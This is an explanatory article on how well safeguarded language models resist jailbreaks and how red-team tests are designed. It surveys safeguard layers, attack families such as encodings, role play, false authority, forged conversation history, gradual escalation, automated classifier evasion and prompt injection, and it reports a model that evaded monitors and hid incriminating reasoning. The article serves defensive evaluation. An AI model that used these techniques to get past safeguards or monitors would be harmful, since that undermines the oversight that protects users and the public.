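# How well safeguarded language models resist jailbreaks, and how to test it

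## What safeguards do and what robustness means

A large language model is a program that generates text in reply to a written prompt and, given the right tools, carries out tasks on a computer. A few users want help with things the developer has ruled out, such as making a chemical weapon or breaking into a company's network. A safeguard is any measure, inside the model or around it, meant to stop the model from giving such harmful help. A jailbreak is a prompting technique that gets past the safeguards. Developers and outside testers look for jailbreaks by red teaming, which means attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses. A model is robust to the extent that such attacks fail or take a great deal of effort.

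Robustness comes in degrees. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 covers two years of government testing, in which experts found a widely applicable jailbreak in every system they attacked. So a claim that a model is robust needs much more detail, starting with which safeguards the attacker faced.

### One request, layer by layer

When a customer asks a chatbot how to produce a toxic gas, the first safeguard is that the developer has already trained the model to refuse such questions. Refusal training can cover any subject and lets the model take the whole conversation into account, but it only gives the model a tendency to refuse, which unfamiliar wording can weaken. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of leading models by the nonprofit FAR.AI, describes disguises such as text encodings, which can put a request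 into a form on which the model has had less safety training. Greater general capability does not fix this by itself. When the UK AI Security Institute compared models' scores on a standard capability benchmark with their resistance to attacks from a public contest, capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness.

The developer can add classifiers around the model, which are separate models or probes that flag harmful requests or answers so that the system can block them. An input classifier scores the prompt before the model writes anything. It does badly when no single part of the prompt looks harmful. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the developer Anthropic, reports that attackers scattered a harmful question through harmless computer code and had the model reassemble it. A classifier is also usually smaller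 than the model it guards, so an attacker may be able to use a language or encoding that the model understands but the classifier does not.

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can check that too. This helps only to the extent that the reasoning reveals what the model is doing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and that it sometimes evaded monitors when testers told it to. Those tests concerned sabotage by the model, not jailbreaks by users, but a misuse monitor that depends on written reasoning has the same weakness.

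A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it works, rather than the text. Probes add little computation because they reuse those numbers, while a text classifier has to run a second language model over the whole exchange. Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes this advantage.

It is less clear how well probes hold up under attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, trained one on Vicuna-7B, a small and fairly old open model. Given one harmful and one harmless prompt, the probe scored the harmful one higher about 93% of the time. It blocked none of the prompts that an attacker had optimised with access to the probe, because the optimisation had moved their scores into the harmless range. Cunningham and colleagues got much better results by combining a probe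 with a text classifier. In more than 1,700 hours of human red teaming, nobody found a jailbreak that got all eight target questions answered in as much detail as an unguarded model would give. The two results are compatible because Alotaibi and Ahmed's attacker could check each candidate prompt against the probe itself, while a customer of a commercial service normally learns only whether an answer came back.

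Next, an output classifier scores the answer as the model generates it and can cut it off midway, even if the prompt looked innocent. Attackers evaded this classifier by having the model replace the names of chemicals with harmless-sounding ones, so that the answer made sense only when read with the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues responded with a classifier that scores the prompt and answer together. Red-teamers found 2 serious jailbreaks in 226,000 queries against it, compared with 13 in 695,000 against separate input and output classifiers. That is about half the rate, but the estimate is uncertain because it rests on only two jailbreaks.

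Products combine these parts in different ways. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a probe that screens all traffic and passes anything related to cybersecurity to a larger classifier. The results from the probe and the classifier together determine whether the request is blocked. On most interfaces, a blocked request then goes to an older, less capable model, so the customer may still get an answer, but not from the model under test.

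All of these classifiers need a threshold, and a strict one causes over-refusal, the blocking of harmless requests. A system that blocked everything would be perfectly robust but useless. Cunningham and colleagues therefore report that their final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, down from 0.38% for the previous version.

The last layer monitors activity across an account. Someone who splits a harmful project into fifty harmless-looking questions may never trigger a classifier, but the questions together can reveal the user's goal. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes software that summarises individual interactions, then analyses the summaries for abuse that is visible only in aggregate. OpenAI tells companies that build on its models that it responds to repeated high-risk requests with an error and a warning email, and that it cuts off access if the requests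 continue, usually after seven days. It can also hold back an answer while it runs extra checks. It can block a single end user if the company attaches a stable identifier to each person's requests, which OpenAI recommends but does not require.

Account-level enforcement is inherently slow, so users may get some harmful answers before it takes effect. It also depends on keeping banned users from opening new accounts, which OpenAI partly leaves to its business customers. Enforcement can also change how other safeguards behave. For example, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users its systems have flagged as potentially high-risk, so a prompt that works on a new account can fail on a flagged one.

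### Why the layers do not simply multiply

If one layer lets through 10% of attacks and a second lets through 10%, it is tempting to conclude that 1% get past both. That holds only if the layers fail independently. For two layers that process the same prompts, with pass rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, Alotaibi and Ahmed give the share that gets past both as

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)},$$

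where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two layers' failures. With both rates at 10% and a correlation of 0.5, the result is 5.5%, more than five times the naive figure. The second layer still helps, just by much less than the multiplication promised.

Even the corrected formula does not describe a real deployment, where layers run one after another and an attacker targets the whole system. When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked a full stack of seven safeguards, it let through more attacks than they had estimated from the separate layers, in every comparison precise enough to tell. It also refused 83% of harmless requests, against an estimated 60%. Their models were small and old, so the exact figures will not carry over to a current commercial system, but testers probably still need to attack the assembled system.

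### Hosted and downloadable models

Nearly everything above assumes a hosted model, which the developer runs on its own computers and sells access to. The developer can then monitor traffic, ban accounts, and add or retrain a classifier when someone reports a jailbreak.

Other developers publish their models' weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, for anyone to download. People who download them can run the model on machines they control and leave out the classifiers, and the developer has no traffic to monitor or account to close. Refusal training is part of the weights, but the UK AI Security Institute notes that basic techniques remove it cheaply. Releasing a better-defended version doesn't change copies of the old one. The institute mentions early evidence for one safeguard that might survive, removing certain harmful material from the training data so the model never learns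 it, but it's still unclear how precisely or how well this works.

For a downloadable model, a high refusal rate therefore describes only how the model behaves for people who don't modify it.

### What kind of attack

The user is the adversary in the toxic gas example, but may be the victim when the model is an AI agent, which carries out multi-step tasks such as reading email or browsing the web. In prompt injection, an attacker tries to make an agent break its rules by planting instructions in what it is told or reads. The injection is indirect when the instructions are hidden in outside content such as a web page. For example, an agent asked to summarise a page containing such instructions might forward its owner's private files to a stranger.

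Safeguards against misuse are poorly suited to prompt injection. A classifier trained on weapons questions is unlikely to flag an ordinary-looking email, and banning the account would punish the user instead of the attacker. But a user who directs an agent to commit fraud is still misusing it, whatever tools the agent has. Anthropic tests malicious use of agents and prompt injection separately, and a good score on one is not evidence about the other.

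Jailbreaks also differ in how many requests they work on. A narrow one works on a single request or a few. A universal jailbreak is one technique that works on most or all harmful requests in a domain. It worries developers more because a project like building a weapon raises many questions, and the attacker can reuse the technique for each. Studies set different thresholds for success. Timm and colleagues require success on more than 75% of the requests in a domain. Cunningham and colleagues define a universal jailbreak generally as one that works on a majority of requests, count a "high-risk vulnerability" from six of their eight questions upwards, and reserve their headline result for attacks that answer all eight. An attack that answers exactly six of eight would meet the majority and high-risk thresholds but not the other two. Even when a study reports no universal jailbreak, fairly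 alarming partial ones may therefore still exist.

An attacker fixes a static attack in advance, but revises an adaptive attack in light of the target's responses or designs it against the target's particular defence. Timm and colleagues used only static attacks, 1,500 in total, mostly because searching against a live model is expensive. They note that adaptive methods can be particularly effective against the best-defended targets. They found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI, in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), calls this result "not a certificate of safety", which seems right.

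Adaptive attacks also differ in effectiveness. One of the safeguards that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested was a separate classifier model. The first adaptive attack succeeded against it 3% of the time, and a second kind succeeded 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the search budget.

### What an attack success rate leaves out

Those last percentages are attack success rates (ASRs), which measure the share of either attack attempts or harmful requests on which the attack succeeds. These two shares can differ greatly. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that studies often leave unclear how they computed their ASRs.

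Suppose a tester has 100 harmful requests and an attack that works 1% of the time on each. If the tester tries each request once and the judge (the person or model that decides whether an attack succeeded) makes no mistakes, about one request will yield a harmful answer, for an attack success rate (ASR) of about 1%. The examples that follow change one of these conditions at a time.

The same model's ASR rises from 1% to about 60% if each request gets 90 independent attempts and counts as broken when any of them works, since $1-0.99^{90}\approx 0.6$. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) uses this calculation to make the same point.

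If we go back to one attempt and replace 20 of the requests with harmless questions that the model always answers, the ASR rises to about 21%. Test sets do contain such questions. Chouldechova and colleagues looked through the 160 "harmful" requests in one large published comparison and found one about how subscriptions to adult websites work.

Alternatively, evaluators can keep the original requests and use a fallible judge. The automated judge of Timm and colleagues missed 23.6% of true jailbreaks and counted 2.3% of failures as successes. Those error rates are respectable, but if an attack truly succeeded 1% of the time, the measured success rate would be $0.01\times0.764+0.99\times0.023$, or about 3%, and three quarters of the measured successes would be false alarms.

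Less accurate judges distort the attack success rate (ASR) more. Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and gave them to three small open models. The ASR was 96.0% when the judge only searched for refusal phrases, and 2.7% when another language model scored how specific and convincing the answers were. Of the 50 responses they reviewed from one model, 31 had only translated the request back into English.

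Robustness also depends on the attacker's skill. Timm and colleagues assembled attacks on Grok 4.5 from a common stock of parts. Of 1,000 random combinations, 63 were universal in at least one domain, compared with 385 of the 500 that one experienced red-teamer put together.

### Questions to put to a robustness claim

- Is the claim about misuse by the user or about the hijacking of an agent?
- What did the testers attack: the bare model, or the service that customers use, with its classifiers and account-level enforcement running?
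- Who were the attackers, what did they know about the defence, and could they revise their attacks?
- Which requests did they use, and would an answer really help someone do harm?
- How many attempts did each request get, and what counted as a universal jailbreak?
- Who or what judged the answers, and how often was that judge wrong in each direction?
- How many hours or dollars did a successful attack take?
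- How many harmless requests do the same safeguards block?
- When someone finds a jailbreak, can the developer still do anything about it?

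## The main kinds of jailbreak and the weaknesses they exploit

Jailbreak prompts vary widely in wording, but most exploit a handful of weaknesses. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) described two weaknesses in how developers train models to refuse, and researchers still start from that account. It explains much about current systems but not everything, because attackers now often have to get past classifiers as well.

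### Competing aims and uneven safety training

Developers train a language model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The first weakness is that these aims can conflict. For example, an attacker might make a harmful request and tell the model to open its answer with an enthusiastic phrase. The instruction about the opening is harmless, so the model's training favours obeying it. Once the answer has begun that way, a refusal would be a very unlikely continuation.

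The second weakness, which Wei and colleagues call mismatched generalisation, is that safety training doesn't cover everything the model can do. A model learns from a vast range of text and picks up skills such as reading Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as letters and digits. Safety training uses far fewer examples, probably none of them in Base64, so the model may understand an encoded request without having learned to refuse it.

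Wei and colleagues tested both ideas on 32 harmful requests, taken mostly from developers' own red teaming. GPT-4 answered 22% of them when asked to begin with an enthusiastic opening, compared with 6% when the opening was a plain greeting. Forbidding the usual phrases of a refusal worked on 25%, and reversing those rules worked on none. These comparisons suggest that the content of the instructions mattered, not just the extra text. The evidence for the proposed explanation is less direct, because the researchers could not inspect how OpenAI and Anthropic had trained their models.

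The Base64 results suggest that more capable models are not necessarily safer. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand the encoded requests, while the more capable GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34% of them. Wei and colleagues concluded that scale alone would fix neither weakness.

### Stories, documents and false credentials

An old family of attacks puts the harmful request inside a story, a lesson or a role. *JailBound* (2026), which classifies attacks by mechanism, includes administrative scenarios in this family. These framings mostly exploit competing aims, because the developer wants the model to write fiction and play characters well. An unusual style can also exploit uneven safety training. *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026) attributes the success of harmful requests in verse mainly to safety training that did not cover verse, but adds that both weaknesses probably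 operate at once.

Refusal training can block a framing that the developer has anticipated. When Wei and colleagues tested a role-play prompt from a public sharing site, it worked on 75% of their requests to GPT-4. It worked on none with Claude v1.3, which Anthropic had apparently trained against harmful role play. But Claude also refused a harmless question in the same framing, and at least one of the 28 attacks tested still worked on it for every harmful request. An output classifier should handle new role-play framings better, because a usable weapons recipe contains much the same information in any framing.

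In a related family of jailbreaks, the attacker gives the model a technical document, a piece of code or structured data to complete, with a gap that the harmful answer would fill. This exploits the earliest part of the model's training, which was predicting how documents continue, because documents rarely break off into a refusal. *JailBound* adds that models' safeguards are often weaker in programming contexts. The output classifier is again the natural safeguard, provided it is trained on code and data formats as well as ordinary prose.

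In a false-authority attack, the attacker claims to be a specialist, or invents a policy that permits the answer, and the model has no way to check. Where the claim appears matters as well as how it is worded. Timm and colleagues note that models trust the system prompt, the standing instructions that a business sets for its chatbot, more than a user's messages. Models also sometimes treat the results of a tool, such as a web search, as more authoritative than the user.

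Developers respond to this with a form of refusal training called the instruction hierarchy, which teaches the model whose instructions take priority. Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, point out that the hierarchy is designed for instructions that contradict each other. A user's false claim to be a toxicologist doesn't contradict any other instruction. For the most dangerous requests, a classifier that blocks the answer regardless of the user's stated profession is probably a better safeguard.

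An attacker can also plant examples of compliance. Many developers' interfaces let the customer supply the earlier part of a conversation, so the attacker can write a false history in which the model has already answered several harmful questions. The model tends to continue the pattern. Shida and colleagues describe a similar effect in an agent built on gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. Once the context suggested that the user was doing legitimate work, the agent went along with harmful actions 98.8% of the time, although the researchers do not say how many scenarios they ran. A chat product that keeps its own record of the conversation prevents this forgery. If customers can supply the history, the developer needs a classifier that judges each new answer on its content, regardless of the answers before it.

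### Encodings and the weaker monitor

Ciphers, rare languages and text hidden in images exploit uneven safety training, and they can get past a classifier that is worse at interpreting them than the model it guards. Wei and colleagues concluded that safeguards need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. The UK AI Security Institute says a more capable model can be easier to attack if its monitor has not improved with it.

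Recent tests confirm that models differ in what they can decode. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, an Anthropic study, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers who had attacked deployed safeguards. Nineteen used ciphers. Of the several Claude models tested, Opus 4.5 could decode ciphers that the smaller Haiku 4.5 could not. Cunningham and colleagues built Anthropic's classifiers from Haiku models and used them to guard the much larger Opus 4.

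However, the smaller model does not need to decode everything. A classifier can learn to recognize and block messages that look enciphered. It can also check the answer. Cunningham and colleagues found that a harmful question scattered through computer code often became detectable once the model began to respond, because the model reassembled the pieces in a form that resembled known ciphers.

Zhu and colleagues' figures suggest that this works for most encodings but not all. They ran each jailbreak on 25 harmful biology requests and scored the resulting exchanges with Anthropic's latest deployed classifier. Some complex ciphers got 52% to 92% of exchanges past it, while most of the other jailbreaks got almost none. So the monitor doesn't seem to need to match the model exactly, but the gap that Wei and colleagues described in 2023 was still there in 2026. An attack that gets past the classifier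 can still fail, because the model might refuse or garble its answer.

Jailbreaks can make a model's answers less accurate, which used to give defenders some protection. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks that split up the request and disguised the answer. One cut Claude Opus 4's score on a hard science test from 74.2% to 32.3%, and the other cut it to 49%. More capable models lose less accuracy. In Zhu and colleagues' study, Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy across all 28 jailbreaks and five tests, while Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when allowed to reason at length. Developers therefore can't count on a complicated cipher to make the answers useless.

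Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) give a theoretical argument in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that monitors weaker than the models they guard must sometimes fail. The argument uses time-lock puzzles, which are cryptographic puzzles that are quick to make but take a set amount of computation to open. An attacker hides a harmful request in such a puzzle. A model that runs for long enough can open it and comply, but under standard cryptographic assumptions, a prompt filter that runs significantly faster cannot tell the puzzle from an innocent prompt.

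The theorem proves that such models can exist, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the one they construct behaves in a contrived way. It also concerns filters that have no access to the model's internals, so it does not rule out detecting the attack with a probe that reads them. An output classifier also has an easier task if the model answers in plain language. Their corresponding result for output filters applies where harm is hard to recognise, which is not usually the case with instructions for making nerve gas.

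Defending against encodings takes several layers. Timm and colleagues recommend probes, filters that can interpret common encodings, and monitoring of the model's written reasoning, which may show the content plainly even when the visible answer is encoded.

### Escalation over a conversation

Safeguards that judge one message at a time can also miss gradual escalation, in which the attacker starts with innocent questions and moves towards the harmful one in small steps, each building on the model's previous answers. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) cites a collection of 537 such conversations written by people as evidence that skilled humans exploit the flow of a dialogue in ways that automated single prompts do not.

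*SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026), a survey with its own experiments, compared attacks while matching the length of the conversation or the number of queries. It found that success depended more on how deliberately the attacker organised the steps than on length or query count. To test whether safeguards fail over long conversations, testers therefore need attackers who plan their steps, because padding a conversation with extra text is a poor test.

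Li and colleagues distinguish four ways to organise an attack over time. An attacker can escalate the dialogue, change strategy after refusals, explore several versions of a conversation in parallel, or split the project among separate sessions and combine the answers afterwards. A single attack may use more than one of these methods. The survey includes experiments on only the first two methods.

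The right safeguard depends on where the user's intent becomes visible. A classifier that reads the whole conversation can catch escalation. If the user splits a project among separate sessions, the developer needs account-level enforcement, which works only if the developer can link those sessions, perhaps across several accounts.

### Automated search

All the kinds of jailbreak described so far start with a person's idea of what might persuade or confuse a model. Automated search replaces much of that insight with trial and error. Some methods use access to the model's weights to find odd strings of text that make it more likely to comply. Others need only the model's replies. In one early method, a second language model rewrote the prompt after each failure and typically succeeded within about twenty queries.

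The weakness here is that any safeguard makes some mistakes, and a fixed safeguard keeps making the same ones while the attacker looks for them. The strongest attack in Zhu and colleagues' comparison, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, searches for text that makes the classifier misjudge a question when placed in front of it. In tests on three Claude models, 92% to 100% of the requests got past Anthropic's deployed classifier, and the models lost less than 5% of their accuracy. The researchers suspect that the added text misleads the classifier while the model ignores it.

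This attack fits the 2023 explanation only loosely. One could call it a failure of the classifier's training to generalise, but it has little to do with competing aims inside the model, and teaching the model about one more disguise would not fix the cause. A practical drawback of searching is that it produces a stream of failed and suspicious requests, which account-level enforcement can detect. The developer of a hosted model can also retrain the classifier during the search.

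### Combining techniques

Real attacks usually mix these families. Timm and colleagues' taxonomy for FAR.AI divides jailbreaks into 67 building blocks:

- 23 core strategies, which carry the harmful request, such as the unfinished document.
- 21 augmentations, which support the request, such as an expert persona or planted examples.
- 17 transforms, which change the form of the content, such as an encoding or an image of the text.
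- 6 follow-ups, which are fixed messages for use after the model's first reply.

An attack in their scheme has one core strategy, any selection of augmentations, at most one transform and at most one follow-up. They allow only one transform because models often cannot make sense of a request after several. If all the parts fitted together, the number of possible attacks would be

$$23\times 2^{21}\times 18\times 7\approx 6\times 10^{9},$$

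where 18 and 7 include the option of using no transform or no follow-up. Some parts are incompatible, which leaves hundreds of millions of valid combinations, before any changes of wording.

Combining techniques can succeed on more requests than trying each one separately. Wei and colleagues combined the enthusiastic opening, the ban on refusal phrases and Base64. On Claude v1.3, the three techniques had worked separately on 0%, 16% and 38% of requests, so trying each in turn could have succeeded on at most 54%. The combination succeeded on 66%, a difference of only about four requests out of 32. There was no such gain on GPT-4, where the combination worked on 56% and the separate techniques on 22%, 25% and 34%, which add up to 81%. Adding further techniques raised the success rate on GPT-4 to 94%.

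The number of valid ways to combine jailbreak techniques overstates the number of useful ones. In *Compositional Jailbreaking*, Bugnot, Choi and colleagues (2026) took 12 simple ways of rewriting a prompt and tried all 132 ordered pairs on 520 harmful requests. Most pairs did no better than the stronger of their two parts, often because one change undid or interfered with the other. In a small share of pairs, the changes reinforced each other. The models were old (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a DeepSeek model), but Timm and colleagues saw something similar in current ones. Their experienced red-teamer relied on a small set of effective blocks, while random selection included many that contributed nothing or made the attack less effective.

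It is less certain why some combinations work. Shida and colleagues suggest that several simultaneous demands overload the model's reasoning, so that it neglects safety. One framing technique jailbroke gpt-oss-20b in one of seven categories of harm, adding a second raised this to five, and adding a third made no further difference. However, they did not measure overload directly, and they give no separate results for the second and third techniques, so one of those may have produced most of the effect alone. They also offer a simpler explanation, that a model may have learned to refuse each technique separately without having seen them together. Timm and colleagues also report that more reasoning generally makes models harder to jailbreak, which suggests that the extra deliberation usually helps more than it distracts.

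### Why blocking known prompts is not enough

Developers block jailbreak prompts that become widely known, which stops people who copy them. Timm and colleagues expected this, so they took the mechanism from each published attack and wrote new text around it. They tested 1,000 random combinations on Grok 4.5 and found 63 universal jailbreaks. If that sample is representative, there are more than six million others, many of them near duplicates, and a list of forbidden prompts would block very few of them.

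Exact matching can work when the defender knows the exact text to block, such as a password. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a filter that searched a model's answers for known secrets, and none leaked in 15,000 attacks. But dangerous chemistry, and the prompts that ask for it, can be worded in any number of ways, so a misuse safeguard has to recognise meaning. When someone reports a new jailbreak, the developer should therefore test many variants of it, including combinations with other techniques, before calling it fixed.

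### Why attacks transfer

An attack transfers when it succeeds on a model or request it was not developed against. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) describes an early case where prompts developed by automated search on two open models worked more than 45% of the time on GPT-4 and Claude-1, and more than 85% of the time on GPT-3.5. Newer models resist those strings better, but attacks still transfer.

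Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, studied why jailbreaks transfer between models. They ran 33 jailbreak techniques on 313 harmful requests in 20 open models, sampling ten answers to each prompt. To measure how similarly the models represent text internally, they took 10,000 harmless prompts, found the 100 others that each model represents most similarly to each one, and compared these lists between models. When two models were very similar, an attack's strength on one was always a good guide to its success on the other. Some dissimilar models also shared vulnerabilities, so similarity makes transfer likely but isn't required for it.

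Angell and colleagues tested whether similar representations cause jailbreaks to transfer by training three models to imitate other models' replies to harmless requests. The similarity rose, in one case from 0.28 to 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, and jailbreaks developed on the imitators then worked better on the originals. They conclude that jailbreaks exploit a flaw in the representations, deeper than the patchy safety training that Wei and colleagues blamed. The experiment does not really separate the two explanations, because safety training may well leave the same gaps in two models that represent text in much the same way.

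Either way, transfer weakens account-level enforcement. An attacker can do the trial and error on a downloaded model, where the hosted service's provider sees none of the failures, and then use a prompt that works on the service at the first attempt. But the 20 models had only refusal training as protection. An attack prepared on such a model has not been tested against a classifier, which is why Angell and colleagues recommend external classifiers. Timm and colleagues' results are consistent with this advice. They found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, whose developers had spent more than a year building layered defences.

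## Setting up a test: who attacks, what they seek and what counts as success

When a developer reports that testers found no universal jailbreak, the result depends partly on the harmful requests, testers, prizes and definition of success that the organisers chose before testing began. Changing any of these can raise or lower the attack success rate even if the model stays the same.

### The harmful requests

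MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, chose 264 harmful requests for a jailbreak test from about 12,000 it had on file (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*). It tried the requests on 12 models and kept those that at least two answered unsafely. Among these, it favoured requests that most of the other models handled safely. Two reviewers then picked 24 requests for each of 11 kinds of harm, preferring short, direct ones that were easy to turn into jailbreaks.

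This screening confirms that each request can get a harmful answer from some model. But it also removes requests that nearly every model refuses when asked plainly, which probably include some of the most dangerous ones. The benchmark's average is therefore a poor guide to how models handle the worst requests.

MLCommons also put each chosen request to the tested models without a jailbreak. Across eight downloadable models, 11.08% of answers were unsafe without a jailbreak and 18.65% with one. The second figure alone would greatly overstate the effect of the jailbreaks, which added 7.57 percentage points. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers with a jailbreak than without one. They may have learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, or failed to understand the altered requests.

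A control with no safeguards is just as useful. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier Anthropic campaign in which testers attacked a model guarded by classifiers. The researchers replayed a sample of the testers' prompts on a model that had not been trained to refuse. Only about 16% of the prompts produced an answer that counted as harmful, probably because testers had changed the meaning of the questions to get them past the safeguards. Most of the prompts would have failed even without safeguards, so a low ASR per attempt would have overstated how well the classifiers worked.

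Some questions are also much harder to get answered than others. Sharma and colleagues used ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Only four reports contained a passing answer to the hardest question, compared with more than 30 for the easiest. With so few questions, replacing one or two could change whether any attack counts as universal. Sharma and colleagues recommend choosing questions that a real attacker would need answered. Cunningham and colleagues replaced four of their eight questions partway through their campaigns, so the results for their last two systems are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

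### What testers are told to look for

Instructions to testers vary widely. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of them manual and the rest automated. Some organisers only asked people to make the AI behave badly, while others named one risk and listed its subcategories. Some gave worked examples of attacks or defined what counts as harm, and others did neither.

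Feffer and colleagues then tested whether such differences matter. They took five real sets of instructions and had a language model rewrite each one for three kinds of harm (to people's autonomy, bodies or minds) at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. The same attacking model used each version to write 100 prompts for each of five downloadable models, and revised the prompts in response to the replies. Another model judged the results. After the researchers dropped failed runs, 20,812 attacks remained.

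| Feature of the instructions | ASR |
|---|---|
| Harm described broadly / in some detail / very specifically | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| With examples / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With a definition of harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |

Organisers should avoid vague instructions, which may expose more failures but miss the ones they care about. Attacks on GLM-5.2, a large and fairly well-guarded model, succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions mentioned only physical harm and 5.3% of the time when they named a specific poison. A vague instruction lets the attacker drift towards milder harms that the model guards against less carefully, and the ASR counts every success equally.

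The kind of harm named in the instructions affected the odds of success nearly as much as the choice of target model. A typical change in the kind of harm shifted the odds by a factor of 1.24, and a typical change in the target model shifted them by a factor of 1.31. Neither effect is large, and the instructions and the target together explained only about a tenth of the variation in outcomes.

The evidence on length, examples and definitions is weaker, because the researchers did not vary these features independently. Examples and definitions came with the original instructions, and there were only five of these, so some other feature of the texts might explain the results. The patterns did reappear when a frontier model wrote the attacks, but people may respond differently from language models, and an experienced red-teamer can ignore a badly written brief. For now, the safest lesson is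 that organisers should publish their instructions with their results, or at least describe them.

### Access

Outside researchers often can't get permission to attack the best-defended models. Feffer and colleagues asked several companies for permission, received no reply and did not test their models. MLCommons excluded hosted models for now, partly because their terms of service may forbid such tests. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of automated judges, also excluded them, partly because harmful queries often got accounts suspended. As a result, much independent research on measuring jailbreaks uses downloadable models whose main protection is refusal training.

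A developer that runs its own campaign can give testers more help than a real attacker would get, which makes a failure to find jailbreaks more convincing. Sharma and colleagues explained the structure of their safeguards to testers. For most of the campaign, they also told testers which of their answers had passed and let them try once more. A novice trying to build a weapon would have no such feedback and might not recognise a wrong answer. Cunningham and colleagues later gave testers free access to the model, along with sample questions and the marking scheme, which improved the quality of the reports.

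Other rules favour the defender. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) required one prompt that would get all five of its biology questions answered from a fresh chat without triggering moderation. Someone who needed a long conversation, or a different approach for each question, would not have qualified. Such a bounty can find a very convenient jailbreak, but it does little to test resistance to patient attackers who escalate gradually.

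### Who takes part

The first large public exercises were open to almost anyone. In 2023, an online competition called HackAPrompt collected more than 600,000 prompts meant to make language models ignore their instructions. That August, more than 2,000 visitors to the DEF CON hacking conference attacked models from eight companies in 50-minute sessions. Events like these collect many kinds of attacks, but 50 minutes is far too short to test a model that might take an expert several days to break.

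Gray Swan, a security company, opened its Arena, a website for red-teaming contests with prizes, in September 2024. In *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026), Gray Swan's chief executive recalls that contestants jailbroke models from every vendor. Some models were jailbroken within minutes, while the better-guarded ones took many hours, but usually no more than about a day. The best performer was a lawyer from Melbourne who happened to be good at it. The Arena's community grew to about 15,000 people, a figure that counts members of a chat channel rather than active attackers.

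That kind of talent is hard to spot from a CV, which is an argument for letting anyone enter. But the chief executive also said that fewer people are now able and willing to attack leading models, because the models are more robust and the tests have moved on to agents. The company's latest contest offers $300,000 in prizes for prompt injection.

Developers who offer bounties on dangerous subjects usually screen applicants. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people from 800 applications, based on their experience, available time and ethical judgement. They estimate that only 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and had at least three blocked. The number of people invited is therefore a poor measure of how hard people tried.

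How testers are screened can also affect whether they find a jailbreak. In one of Cunningham and colleagues' campaigns, no bounty participant found a universal jailbreak, but expert red-teamers outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. A developer relying on the bounty alone would have wrongly concluded that there was none. It is probably best to combine a broad pool of testers, which may turn up unexpected ideas, with a few specialists who can spend weeks on one target.

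### Prizes and secrecy

Testers look for the attacks that organisers pay for. Sharma and colleagues offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions the attack answered, and paid out $95,000 in total. An answer earned its full reward once it had half the detail of an unguarded model's answer, so testers had no financial reason to improve it further. For their later campaigns, Cunningham and colleagues raised the maximum to $35,000, added a 5% bonus for each answer with at least three quarters of the unguarded model's detail, and shifted money from partial attacks to more universal ones.

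These changes encourage people to look for the most worrying attacks. They also make partial jailbreaks less worth reporting, so a fall in reports might come from the new prizes rather than better safeguards.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 programme offered $25,000 to the first person to find a universal jailbreak, and smaller discretionary awards for partial success. Paying only the first finder keeps costs down, but it gives others little reason to look for a second, unrelated weakness. In July, OpenAI made the programme permanent and doubled the reward to $50,000 (*Bio Bug Bounty*, 2026).

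Participants in the OpenAI programme sign a non-disclosure agreement that covers their prompts, the model's answers, their findings and all communications. This secrecy is reasonable because a published jailbreak would help attackers until the developer fixed it. But outsiders learn only what the company discloses, so if no jailbreaks are published from such a programme, that is no evidence that the model is robust. Secrecy also stops testers from building on one another's work, as attackers on public forums can, and this probably makes them less effective. Anthropic partly addresses this in its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, which also accepts reports of jailbreaks that are already circulating publicly.

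### Grading by rubric

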